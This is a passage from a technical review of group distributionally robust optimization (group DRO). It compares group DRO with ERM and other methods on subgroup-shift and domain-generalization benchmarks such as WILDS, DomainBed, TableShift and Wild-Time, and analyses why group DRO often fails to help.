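Group DRO lost almost 30 points on CelebA. Its average accuracy hardly moved, from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men are so rare. The training set includes men with glasses who aren't blond, so glasses as such are nothing new. Only the combination is missing, and mixing the four groups in different proportions can't supply it. (The CelebA figures may be noisy, since few of the blond men in the original test set wear glasses.)

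On Waterbirds, the shift lowered group DRO's score by 2.4 points, from 94.1%, when Jo and colleagues corrected label errors in both the original and shifted versions. In the original dataset, three species of landbird, including the western meadowlark, are labelled "waterbird". If only the shifted version is corrected, group DRO seems to improve after the shift, because the correction alone raises its score by 3.5 points. That is about as large as many of the differences between methods on this dataset.

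A random quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are also deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy is about 75%.

Jo and colleagues' method widens the ambiguity set by letting examples shift within each group. It shifts the features that the network computes just before its last layer, not the pixels. At each training step, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that raises the loss most, pulls them back if they exceed the allowed distance, and then updates the group weights and the network as group DRO does. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's examples can move about eight times as far as the largest group's.

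To choose the overall distance, they simulate a shift within the training data. They arrange each group's examples along a line by similarity, hold out one end for validation, then repeat with the other end. On Waterbirds, the birds at one end tended to have longer beaks than those at the other.

Their method beat group DRO by 12 points on the shifted CelebA and by 2 on the shifted Waterbirds. Its 6-point lead on colored MNIST is less certain, because group DRO's results there had a standard deviation of 8 points. Even so, the method scored 18 points lower on CelebA with the shift than without it. A larger ambiguity set helps only to the extent that the movements it allows resemble the shift that occurs. Training against a similar adversary that ignored the groups did much worse than their method on both photo datasets, at every distance they allowed.

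### Groups that miss the cause

A trainer can also choose the wrong groups. One chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex than for the other, and balancing the data by sex didn't help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed them. When the test data were balanced for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

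*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation in four datasets, one each of digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. Each dataset has a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute that stands in for sex. In the X-ray dataset, the label is fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute is a pacemaker and the second attribute is the patient's actual sex. The spurious attribute matches the label in 95% of training examples for one value of the second attribute and in 80% for the other. In the test set, it matches in 50% for both.

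They trained models with group DRO and with resampling, forming the groups in many different ways. The table gives accuracy for the value of the second attribute with the lower accuracy (in the X-ray data, the sex with the lower accuracy), averaged over both methods and all four datasets.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy | Gap between the two values |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
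| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious attribute alone | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the spurious attribute and the label raised accuracy by 7 points and halved the accuracy gap on the second attribute. Grouping by the second attribute itself did slightly worse than using no groups, even though it seems the obvious choice because the gap appears there.

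This happens because the ambiguity set contains only mixtures of the groups. If the groups are the two values of the second attribute, the spurious attribute matches the label in 95% of one group and 80% of the other, so every mixture has a match rate between 80% and 95%. The test distribution has a match rate of 50%, which puts it outside the set. Grouping by both the spurious attribute and the label separates the matching examples from the others, so some mixture has a match rate of exactly 50%.

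That mixture still differs slightly from the test distribution. Four fifths of the non-matching examples share one value of the second attribute, so giving them more weight creates a new imbalance. Only groups that combine both attributes with the label can reproduce the test distribution exactly, and they gave the best result in the table.

To check this more generally, Alloula and colleagues calculated how close a mixture of each grouping's groups could get to the test distribution, measured by KL divergence. The closest mixture has a divergence of 0.527 for all the groupings that failed, 0.113 for grouping by the spurious attribute and the label, and 0 for grouping by all three together. This measure correlated strongly with performance on every dataset (0.73 to 0.97). But almost all the groupings have a divergence of either about 0.5 or about 0.1, so the correlation mostly reflects whether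 a grouping separates the matching examples from the rest.

It is less clear how much the wrong groups harm performance. On average they lowered it by about one point, which is within the variation between runs, but some groupings lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.) Grouping by the second attribute lowered the AUC in 10 of 16 experiments across four correction methods and four datasets. Alloula and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, so better tuning might have changed some of these results.

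Randomly splitting the correct groups into smaller ones made almost no difference. When half of the group labels were wrong, accuracy was 74.1%, still above ERM's 70.5%. More groups therefore seem safer than fewer when it's unclear how finely to divide a suspected attribute, as long as each group has enough examples to learn from.

Alloula and colleagues could calculate the divergences because they had designed the shift. Someone training a model without knowing the test distribution has to find the cause of the errors first, for example by looking at what the misclassified cases have in common.

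## Does it help on domains never seen in training?

Group DRO can work well when someone has identified the right groups in advance, but nobody can identify them for a hospital or camera that hasn't supplied any data yet. Researchers usually treat each training domain as a group instead, hoping that a model that does well at its worst training hospital will also do well at a new one. In the two largest tests of this idea, both from 2020, group DRO did no better overall than ERM on new domains.

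### Nine kinds of new domain in WILDS

Koh and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO on all ten WILDS datasets, using standard networks such as ResNet and DenseNet for images and DistilBERT for text. For tuning, they used a separate validation set with its own shift. In iWildCam, for example, the training, validation and test photographs come from three different sets of cameras.

The table gives test scores, with standard deviations across at least three runs in brackets. PovertyMap's score is a correlation between predicted and actual wealth, and the others are percentages.

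| Dataset | What is new in the test data | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | cameras | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | −7.1 |
| RxRx1 | batches of cell experiments | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | −6.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecular structures | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | −4.8 |
| GlobalWheat | wheat fields | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | −3.3 |
| Py150 | code repositories | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | −2.0 |
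| Camelyon17 | hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | −1.9 |
| FMoW | years | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | −1.5 |
| Amazon | reviewers | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.5 |
| PovertyMap | countries | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | −0.06 |
| CivilComments | nothing (only proportions change) | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | +14.0 |

Group DRO's deficits on iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150 are larger than the two methods' standard deviations added together, so they are probably real. The deficits on the other five datasets fall within that sum. On Camelyon17, runs of the same method differ so much that a gap of 1.9 points is not evidence of a difference between the methods. Still, group DRO has the lower mean on all nine datasets, which would have a 1 in 512 chance of happening if the two methods were equally good.

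There is plenty of room for improvement on unseen domains. On iWildCam, ERM scores 47.0 on photographs from cameras seen in training and 16 points lower on photographs from new cameras.

Koh and colleagues also tested CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features, and IRM, which penalizes features whose best linear classifier varies between domains. IRM had a lower mean score than ERM on every dataset with new domains where it could be applied, and CORAL beat ERM only on iWildCam, by 1.8 points. So group DRO isn't the only method that has difficulty with new domains.

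Even on CivilComments, much of the gain may come from balancing the groups. CORAL and IRM scored about 66% there, which Koh and colleagues attribute to their code sampling the minority groups more often. If they are right, balancing explains all but about 4 points of group DRO's 14-point gain.

### Why the worst training domain can be a poor guide

A domain can have the highest loss because its labels are bad. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) demonstrates this with three small training domains, two of 450 examples and one of 100. After random errors flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large domains, group DRO trained only on that domain, because its loss stayed above the others'. The model was too simple to memorize the wrong labels, so training could not bring the loss down.

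Suppose hospital A has correct labels and hospital B has 20% wrong labels, and a trainer has to choose between two models:

| | Errors against A's labels | Errors against B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 22% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 21% |
| Best achievable | 3% | 20% |

Minimizing the largest error means choosing model 2. With two classes, a model whose true error rate is $e$ disagrees with a fraction $0.2 + 0.6e$ of B's labels, so the true error rates at B are about 3.3% for model 1 and 1.7% for model 2. Model 2 is therefore better by less than 2 points at a new hospital that resembles B, but worse by 8 points at one that resembles A.

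The same thing happens when a domain is harder because the model has less information to work with. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups of patients with different recorded tests. A model can predict outcomes better for groups with more test results, so comparing absolute losses is informative only if the groups' lowest achievable losses are equal. The paper proposes subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss and comparing the excess, which is close to the remedy described earlier for a group with a bad camera. In the example, the excess errors are 1 and 2 points for model 1 and 9 and 1 for model 2, so the choice changes to model 1.

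An experiment in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) supports this remedy. As the gap between the groups' irreducible errors grew, group DRO's worst excess loss rose much faster than that of three other methods, including ERM on the pooled data.

Excess losses correct for noise and difficulty, but group DRO's guarantee still covers only mixtures of the training domains, as *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out. Outside those mixtures, the features that help most in the worst training domain can be the wrong ones. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) cites an earlier argument that group DRO may use features that are unstable across domains and miss a model that works in all of them.

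DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST resembles the mushroom example, but with results from trained networks. The link between a digit's color and its label varies in strength by domain. The table shows how often each rule gives the right answer:

| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by color | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The color rule is right at least 80% of the time in training and the shape rule only 75%, so both group DRO and ERM should learn the color rule. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, both methods scored 10.0% on the new domain, the same as the color rule would score.

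They also held out each of the other two domains in turn. This put the domain where color misleads into the training data, and both methods scored 72% to 73%, close to the 75% limit for predicting from shape. Accuracy depended on whether the training data included a domain that broke the link with color, and the choice between ERM and group DRO made almost no difference.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 algorithms, including ERM and group DRO, holding out each domain in turn. For every algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training domains. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in all. On all datasets except the MNIST ones, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50.

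| Dataset | Domains | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | three links between color and label | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | six angles of rotation | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 77.5% | 76.7% |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product images, photographs | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras in four locations | 46.1% | 43.2% |
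| DomainNet | six styles, such as paintings and infographics | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| Average | | 66.6% | 64.8% |

Most of group DRO's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it trails ERM by 7.6 points, with standard errors of at most 0.2. Without DomainNet, the average gap shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.8. Group DRO also trailed ERM on average under two other rules for choosing the settings, by 0.5 and 0.8 points.

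The DomainNet scores fit the idea that group DRO puts too much weight on one difficult domain. With paintings held out, group DRO was 12.9 points behind ERM (33.8% against 46.7%). With infographics held out, it was 1.3 points behind (17.5% against 18.8%), the smallest gap in both absolute and relative terms. Infographics are cluttered with text and charts, so their loss may stay high in training and lead group DRO to put too little weight on the other styles, which can't happen when infographics are held out. This is a guess from the accuracies, and only one possible explanation.

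The search range may also have hurt group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the algorithms can behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty of zero. But group DRO's step size had a minimum of 0.001. Even at that value, a domain whose loss stays 1 higher than another's for 5,000 steps gets $e^5$, or about 150, times the other's weight.

Their best-known conclusion is that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point. This holds under the selection rule used above, where the best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.5%. Under another rule, which chooses settings by holding out one training domain at a time, CORAL averaged 65.0% in their table, 1.8 points above ERM's 63.2%. However, none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

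Using a better network had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. On the five non-MNIST datasets, replacing a ResNet18 with a ResNet50 raised ERM's average accuracy by about 5 points. The reason ERM does so well is less clear. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* examined many ERM models on three of these benchmarks and found that the standard theory of learning across domains doesn't closely predict which models will do well on a new domain.

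Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that such negative results hold only for the conditions tested, and they question their own datasets. Someone who wants to classify cartoons could collect a few labelled ones, and there may be no reason to expect a network trained only on photographs to classify them well. This objection applies less to WILDS, where the shifts arose in real applications and group DRO did no better.

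More seriously, most benchmarks test each shift at a single strength. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) trained models with ERM and more than 20 other methods, including group DRO, and tested them on digits with ten levels of added noise. Some methods were much better than ERM under heavy noise but much worse under light noise. Testing on one domain could therefore hide a real advantage, or show one that disappears when the shift gets slightly stronger.

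### Wrong labels in every domain

Wrong labels in one domain can mislead group DRO, but when every domain has them, group DRO may have an advantage. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, apply the memorization argument described earlier, that large networks favor the solution with the least to memorize, to label noise. Suppose a stable feature always matches the true label, a spurious feature matches it in a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ training examples, and random errors flip a share $\eta$ of the labels. A model that uses the stable feature has to memorize the $\eta n$ wrong labels. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize more examples than that, and the difference is

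$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, using the spurious feature requires memorizing 10 extra examples if all labels are correct, but only 5 if a quarter are wrong. Label noise therefore reduces the extra memorization needed to use the spurious feature. In a simulation with a linear model and the same values, ERM did almost perfectly on the minority without noise and got steadily worse as the noise increased.

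On Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, group DRO fitted 54.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 74.5% for ERM, according to *Understanding Domain Generalization*. Its test accuracy on noisy data was also clearly higher. But when Qiao and Low extended training from 5,000 to 20,000 steps, group DRO memorized the noise too.

Qiao and Low then added wrong labels to four DomainBed datasets: PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. Averaged over the four, ERM was 0.2 points ahead of group DRO with 10% noise and 0.2 points behind with 25%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, beat both by more than a point at each noise level. They suggest that pretraining and data augmentation shorten the training a network needs, so it has less opportunity to memorize wrong labels.

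All the training domains in these tests had the same noise level, so the results don't contradict the experiment in which group DRO put all its weight on one noisy domain.

### A separate classifier for each domain

If one classifier can't suit every domain, group DRO might do better with several. Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025) try this in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their method, MEDRO, gives each of the $m$ training domains its own final layer, or head, on top of shared features. Write $R_{ij}$ for the loss of domain $i$'s head on data from domain $j$. Training minimizes

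$$\sum_{i} R_{ii} + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{ij},$$

where $\gamma$ is now a constant that sets the importance of the worst case. The sum keeps each head accurate on its own domain. The maximum covers all $m^2$ pairings, so with three training hospitals the adversary can choose among nine losses instead of three. Nobody knows which head suits a new hospital, so MEDRO averages the heads' outputs by default.

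Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set, but the added members are new pairings of heads with the same training data. A new hospital's slides are no more likely to be in the set than before, so any benefit on new domains has to come from better shared features. Their theory gives some reason to expect such features. If every head is nearly optimal on its own domain and its losses on the other domains are all equally low, the features relate to the labels in the same way in every training domain. These conditions are strong and don't extend to domains outside the training set.

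The table compares test scores on three WILDS datasets. HeckmanDG, a competing method, corrects for how domains entered the training set.

| Method | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 68.4 | 23.9 | 0.39 |
| ERM | 84.2 | 31.0 | 0.45 |
| HeckmanDG | 87.3 | 31.8 | 0.51 |
| MEDRO | 87.8 | 31.5 | 0.49 |

MEDRO beats group DRO by 19 points on Camelyon17, but the comparison is mostly unfair. Jeong and colleagues took the group DRO score from earlier work, and it matches the one in WILDS. They started MEDRO from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same pretraining raised ERM from 70.8% to 84.2%, so it may explain most of the lead. MEDRO leads pretrained ERM by 3.6 points on Camelyon17, which is probably a real gain because each figure averages ten runs. Its leads of 0.5 on iWildCam and 0.04 on PovertyMap are within the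 variation between runs.

On iWildCam, MEDRO also had the benefit of random image distortions in training and a step size of 0.0001 for its weights, a hundredth of the usual value. Jeong and colleagues chose the smaller step because it made training more stable. The smaller step might also have helped ordinary group DRO, in which case tuning would partly explain the 7-point loss in WILDS.

One careful control on known groups compared average worst-group accuracy across eight SubpopBench datasets. Group DRO reached 67.4%, a version with several heads but the ordinary objective reached 67.8%, and MEDRO reached 69.5%. This suggests that MEDRO's new objective contributes more than the extra heads do. The control covered only SubpopBench, so it can't show what produced the gain on Camelyon17.

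### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Better pretraining has since raised the baseline that a robust method has to beat. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 88.7% on Camelyon17 for ERM with a pretrained ResNet50, which is 18 points above the original 70.3% in WILDS, though the evaluations may differ in detail. It also reports 96.7% for a new method that isn't a form of DRO. On iWildCam, ERM scored 31.3 and the new method scored 32.7.

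Recent comparisons that include group DRO don't always report new results for it. A table in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) lists averages over five DomainBed datasets of 60.7% for group DRO, 63.9% for ERM and 65.9% for MIRO, a method from 2022. The group DRO scores and error margins are identical to those Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020. The gap to ERM is wider than in the 2020 study partly because the table uses a higher ERM score for DomainNet and leaves out the two MNIST datasets. These figures are weak evidence about how group DRO would perform with a much larger pretrained model.

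Some newer methods try to preserve what a pretrained model has learned. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) updates only a small subset of the model's parameters, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Other methods still look for what domains have in common. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines several expert networks and tests them on DomainBed and iWildCam.

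It is also harder to be sure that a test domain is new to a large pretrained model. CLIP's huge training set of images and captions may have included sketches, clip art and even the test images themselves. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that such leakage often compromises these evaluations and calls for harder tests. When the shift is unfamiliar, pretraining may offer little protection. In the experiments with graded shifts, CLIP models adapted very well to new tasks, but even a mild shift of a kind that was rare in their pretraining data could reduce their accuracy more than it reduced that of models trained from scratch.

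## Does it help on tabular data and over time?

Neural networks dominate work on images and text, but on tables of patient records, survey answers or loan applications, boosted decision trees usually do at least as well. A boosted model adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. DRO losses need a model with gradients, so they don't work with the usual training procedures for trees, and researchers apply DRO to neural networks. A network trained with DRO has to beat both boosted trees and the same network trained with ERM.

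### Fifteen shifts in TableShift

Gardner and colleagues made both comparisons on the 15 tasks of TableShift. Each task holds out one kind of case for testing, such as hospital patients with a different type of insurance, voters in another region or students at other schools. They tuned each of 19 methods for 100 rounds per task and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy on the training domains.

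All the DRO methods used a plain neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Chi-square DRO and CVaR-DRO share one entry in the results. Group DRO used the training domains as its groups, so it could run only on tasks with several training domains. Group DRO with class labels as groups and adversarial label DRO were also included, and both are designed for changes in label frequencies.

The table averages the published per-task accuracies over the nine tasks on which all of these methods ran.

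| Method | Unshifted accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 points |
| XGBoost (trees) | 84.9% | 80.5% | 4.5 points |
| LightGBM (trees) | 84.7% | 80.3% | 4.4 points |
| MLP with ERM | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 points |
| Chi-square DRO and CVaR-DRO | 83.3% | 79.4% | 3.9 points |
| Adversarial label DRO | 83.4% | 79.2% | 4.2 points |
| Group DRO, domains as groups | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 points |
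| Group DRO, classes as groups | 81.8% | 78.0% | 3.8 points |

No form of DRO beat the plain MLP on average. Group DRO with domains as groups was at most 0.2 points ahead of the MLP on any of the nine tasks, and it was 1.6 points behind on the college task. Six other methods designed for new domains did worse, with accuracies on shifted data between 72.0% and 77.7%.

The trees owe much of their lead to one task, predicting long stays in intensive care. In the shifted data, 54.4% of patients had short stays. The MLP, group DRO and the chi-square/CVaR entry all scored exactly 54.4%, so they probably predicted a short stay for nearly everyone, while the trees scored 65.5% to 67.4%. Without this task, XGBoost and LightGBM fall slightly behind the MLP, and only CatBoost stays ahead, by about a point. (For some tasks, Gardner and colleagues picked the held-out domain that hurt XGBoost and LightGBM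 most, which may have given CatBoost an advantage over those two.)

The chi-square/CVaR entry also ran on the six remaining tasks, with very uneven results. On public health insurance, its shifted accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 61.2% for the MLP, and their unshifted accuracies were almost the same. But on hypertension it scored 41.6% against the MLP's 58.3%, and on home loans 43.1% against 53.8%. A model that gave everyone the more common training label would get the same two low scores. Hu and colleagues' experiment on the Adult census data suggests one way this could happen. DRO pushed the predicted probabilities toward one half, and a small change in such predictions can give everyone the same label.

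A plain MLP may be too weak a base for DRO, so Gardner and colleagues also combined group DRO with three stronger networks on five tasks, three of which have several training domains. On those three tasks, group DRO had lower accuracy than ERM on shifted data in five of nine comparisons, equal accuracy in one and higher accuracy in three. All three improvements were on the voting task, where the confidence intervals overlap.

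### Why a smaller drop can be worse

A method can have a smaller drop in accuracy because it was less accurate before the shift. On the food stamp task, group DRO with classes as groups fell 1.9 points in the held-out region, from 77.1% to 75.2%, while the plain MLP fell 2.6 points, from 84.1% to 81.5%. Group DRO was still 6.3 points less accurate than the MLP in the held-out region.

Gardner and colleagues report weak evidence that robust methods shrink the drop in accuracy under shift, but lower accuracy on unshifted data. The average drop is 4.1 points for group DRO and 7.1 for the MLP. But the MLP's average includes ASSISTments, a task about students at new schools, on which its accuracy fell by 35 points. Group DRO's average excludes this task because the method was impractical to run with more than 700 training schools. On the nine tasks they share, the MLP's drop is 4.0 points, so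 group DRO shows no advantage. The omission also makes group DRO's shifted accuracy look higher than the MLP's (79.1% against 77.4%).

The drop was larger where label frequencies changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. In the public health insurance task, 22.4% of people in the unshifted test data had coverage, compared with 63.6% in the shifted data. Group DRO with classes as groups scored only 36.4% on the shifted data, the same as predicting "not covered" for everyone, even though it should suit this kind of change. The tuning rule may be part of the problem, because choosing a model by its accuracy on unshifted data favors one that suits the old label frequencies.

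It is harder to tell how often concept shift occurred, meaning that the right label for a given input changed. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the drop and their measure of concept shift, but that measure compares a network's internal features for the inputs in the two domains, without using the new labels. It would be zero if every label flipped while the inputs stayed the same. TableShift therefore can't rule out that concept shift causes many of the drops, and reweighting the old data can't be relied on to reveal a new relation between inputs and labels.

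### Trees on demographic groups

The same team had earlier compared trees and robust networks on known groups in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022). They trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets, including Adult and two larger collections of census data. Each dataset had four groups, formed from two attributes such as race and sex. The 17 kinds of model included chi-square DRO, CVaR-DRO, group DRO, DORO (which discards outliers) and three methods designed to make predictions fairer.

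The tree-based models matched or beat the robust and fair models on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO and chi-square DRO on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Only DORO on Adult and a fairness method on crime data beat the trees on worst-group accuracy, and neither lead was statistically significant. The trees also took less compute to train and were less sensitive to their settings.

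This is good evidence for trying trees first, but weaker evidence about DRO, because the methods compared differ in both the kind of model and the objective. Also, the groups combine race and sex but not the label, so a model can be accurate on every group while missing most of the people with the rarer label.

### Robust adaptation of pretrained table models

When the groups are defined partly by the label, trees do much worse. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested five datasets, including Adult, with four groups for each attribute, such as women with high incomes. They calculated worst-group accuracy by averaging the lowest group accuracy for each attribute. On Adult, it was 52.6% for XGBoost and 73.9% for group DRO.

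Their main subject is tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. Such a model takes a labelled training set and a new row as input and predicts the row's label without further training. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

| Method | Uses true groups | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with ERM | no | 72.14% | 44.67% |
| XGBoost | no | 72.88% | 46.03% |
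| TabPFN (foundation model) | no | 73.75% | 47.94% |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | no | 73.89% | 48.00% |
| CVaR-DRO | no | 69.10% | 45.62% |
| Chi-square DRO | no | 70.00% | 47.82% |
| TabPFN, robust adaptation with estimated groups | no | 79.31% | 72.57% |
| Group DRO | yes | 76.48% | 71.79% |
| TabPFN, robust adaptation with true groups | yes | 79.26% | 73.66% |
| TabICL (foundation model) with group-balanced examples | yes | 80.05% | 72.00% |

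Group DRO beat an ERM network of the same design by 27 points. Some of that lead may come from tuning. Kim and colleagues tuned group DRO's penalty and used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, while the ERM network had fixed settings and a stopping point chosen by ordinary validation accuracy. ERM's low scores also resemble those in Konti and colleagues' Adult experiment, where the models predicted the less common label too rarely.

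The robust adaptation changes how TabPFN uses the training rows. TabPFN gives each training row $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and predicts a label's probability by adding up the weights of the rows that have that label. The weights are

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot\tilde u)}{\sum_j\exp(k_j\cdot\tilde u)},\qquad \tilde u=u\odot s(u).$$

Here $u$ is a list of numbers that the model computes from the new row, $k_i$ is a similar list for training row $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The small network $s$ rescales $u$ and so changes which training rows count as similar to the new row. Kim and colleagues train only $s$, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model.

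Without true groups, they proceed as follows:

1. Sort the training rows into clusters within each class, using TabPFN's pretrained features. Their selection rule chose two clusters per class every time, which makes four estimated groups.
2. Set aside 70% of the rows as the examples that TabPFN reads, and use the other 30% to compute losses.
3. Train $s$ with group DRO on the estimated groups, including Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups.
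4. Keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy on the estimated groups.

In a simulation, two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups each made up 5%. Before adaptation, TabPFN put 23% of its weight on training rows from the same group for a typical minority row, compared with 97% for a typical majority row. After adaptation, it put 56% on same-group rows for a minority row and 64% for a majority row.

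The improvement on real data is large, but it is not clear how much of it comes from the worst-case objective. The same small network reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.34% with the ordinary objective and 72.57% with group DRO, but Kim and colleagues also selected the final model differently in the two cases. Group balancing is a simpler possible explanation for at least part of the gain. TabICL on its own reached 47.52%, and giving it a group-balanced set of examples raised this to 72.00% without training any parameters (last row of the table). Balancing did about as well as group DRO here, as it did on Waterbirds and CelebA.

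Reweighting individual examples did not help. Kim and colleagues trained with the chi-square objective, where setting a parameter $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training and lower values allow more extreme weights. Worst-group accuracy fell from 47.34% at $\alpha=1$ to 37.75% at 0.4 and 37.14% at 0.1. The table's results for CVaR-DRO and chi-square DRO, from a 2025 benchmark by Tong and colleagues, are close to ERM's.

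The estimated groups are less dependable than the averages suggest. With eight clusters per class instead of two, worst-group accuracy on the five datasets fell from 72.57% to 61.39%. In another test, Kim and colleagues trained models on census data from one US state and tested them on another:

| Worst-group accuracy | Arizona to Massachusetts | Massachusetts to Michigan | Michigan to Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
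| MLP with ERM | 60.2% | 71.3% | 56.3% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 76.2% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| TabPFN | 61.6% | 71.9% | 59.1% |
| Robust adaptation, estimated groups | 69.7% | 66.4% | 68.8% |
| Robust adaptation, true groups | 78.0% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

On the shift from Massachusetts to Michigan, adapting TabPFN with estimated groups did worse than leaving it unadapted, while adapting it with true groups did better. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clusters didn't match the groups they used for scoring.

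Group DRO's gains in these transfers don't contradict TableShift, which used training domains as the groups and measured average accuracy in a new domain. In these transfers, the training groups combined income, race and sex within one state. For the score, Kim and colleagues paired income with race and then with sex, took the lowest group accuracy in the other state for each pairing, and averaged the two. Over the three transfers, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 13.4 points higher than the ERM network's, but its mean group accuracy was only 1.8 points higher, so the benefit that carried over to the new state was mainly a more even distribution of errors.

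### Predicting numbers instead of classes

Hu and colleagues' theorems about f-divergence DRO concern classification, so they leave more room for gains in regression. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compared ten methods on three regression datasets, but group DRO was the only one with a worst-group objective. Two datasets cover the power use of cargo ships, one with simulated and one with real measurements, and the third covers air temperature. The shifted test data come from a later period and also from different wind speeds or climates.

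The table gives the mean absolute error, so lower is better, with the variation over three repetitions in brackets.

| Dataset | Unshifted: ERM | Group DRO | Shifted: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ships (kW) | 875 (12) | 875 (17) | 932 (16) | 934 (15) |
| Real ships (kW) | 996 (35) | 993 (46) | 1,576 (133) | 1,784 (63) |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.353 (0.024) | 1.356 (0.029) | 1.741 (0.008) | 1.734 (0.016) |

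Two of the three comparisons are practically ties. On the real ships, group DRO's error was 13% higher than ERM's, a difference slightly larger than the two methods' variations added together.

This was not visible in the validation data. Kolesnikov chose models by their error on shifted validation data, which came from an earlier period than the test data. On the real ships, that error was 628 kW for ERM and 635 kW for group DRO, well below their errors of about 1,000 kW on the unshifted validation data. In the later test period, the shifted data were much harder than the unshifted data, so a model that did well on the earlier shift could still do badly on the later one.

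### Training on the past

Wild-Time isolates the effect of time. Yao and colleagues trained models on data up to a cutoff date and tested them on later data:

- yearbook photographs from before 1970, then from later years
- satellite images from 2002–2015, then from 2016–2017
- hospital records from 2008–2013, then from 2014 onward
- news headlines, with 2015 as the cutoff
- research preprints from 2007–2022, also divided by date

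They reported the average score over the later periods and the score in the worst period. In a second type of test, they updated the model at each time step and tested it on the next few. In both types of test, performance was on average about 20% lower on later data than on held-out data from the training period.

Group DRO needs training data divided into groups, but gradual change has no natural boundaries. Yao and colleagues therefore slid a window of fixed length along the training period and treated each position as a group. With $T$ time steps and a window of length $L$, this gives $T-L+1$ overlapping groups. For example, 40 years and a five-year window give 36 groups, starting with 1930–1934 and 1931–1935. Group DRO then minimizes the loss on the worst window. A single difficult year has limited influence because each window averages it with neighboring years.

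The adapted methods, including group DRO, did not substantially improve on ERM, and none of the 13 methods closed the performance gap between past and future data. Koh and colleagues similarly found that group DRO had no advantage over ERM on satellite images from later years.

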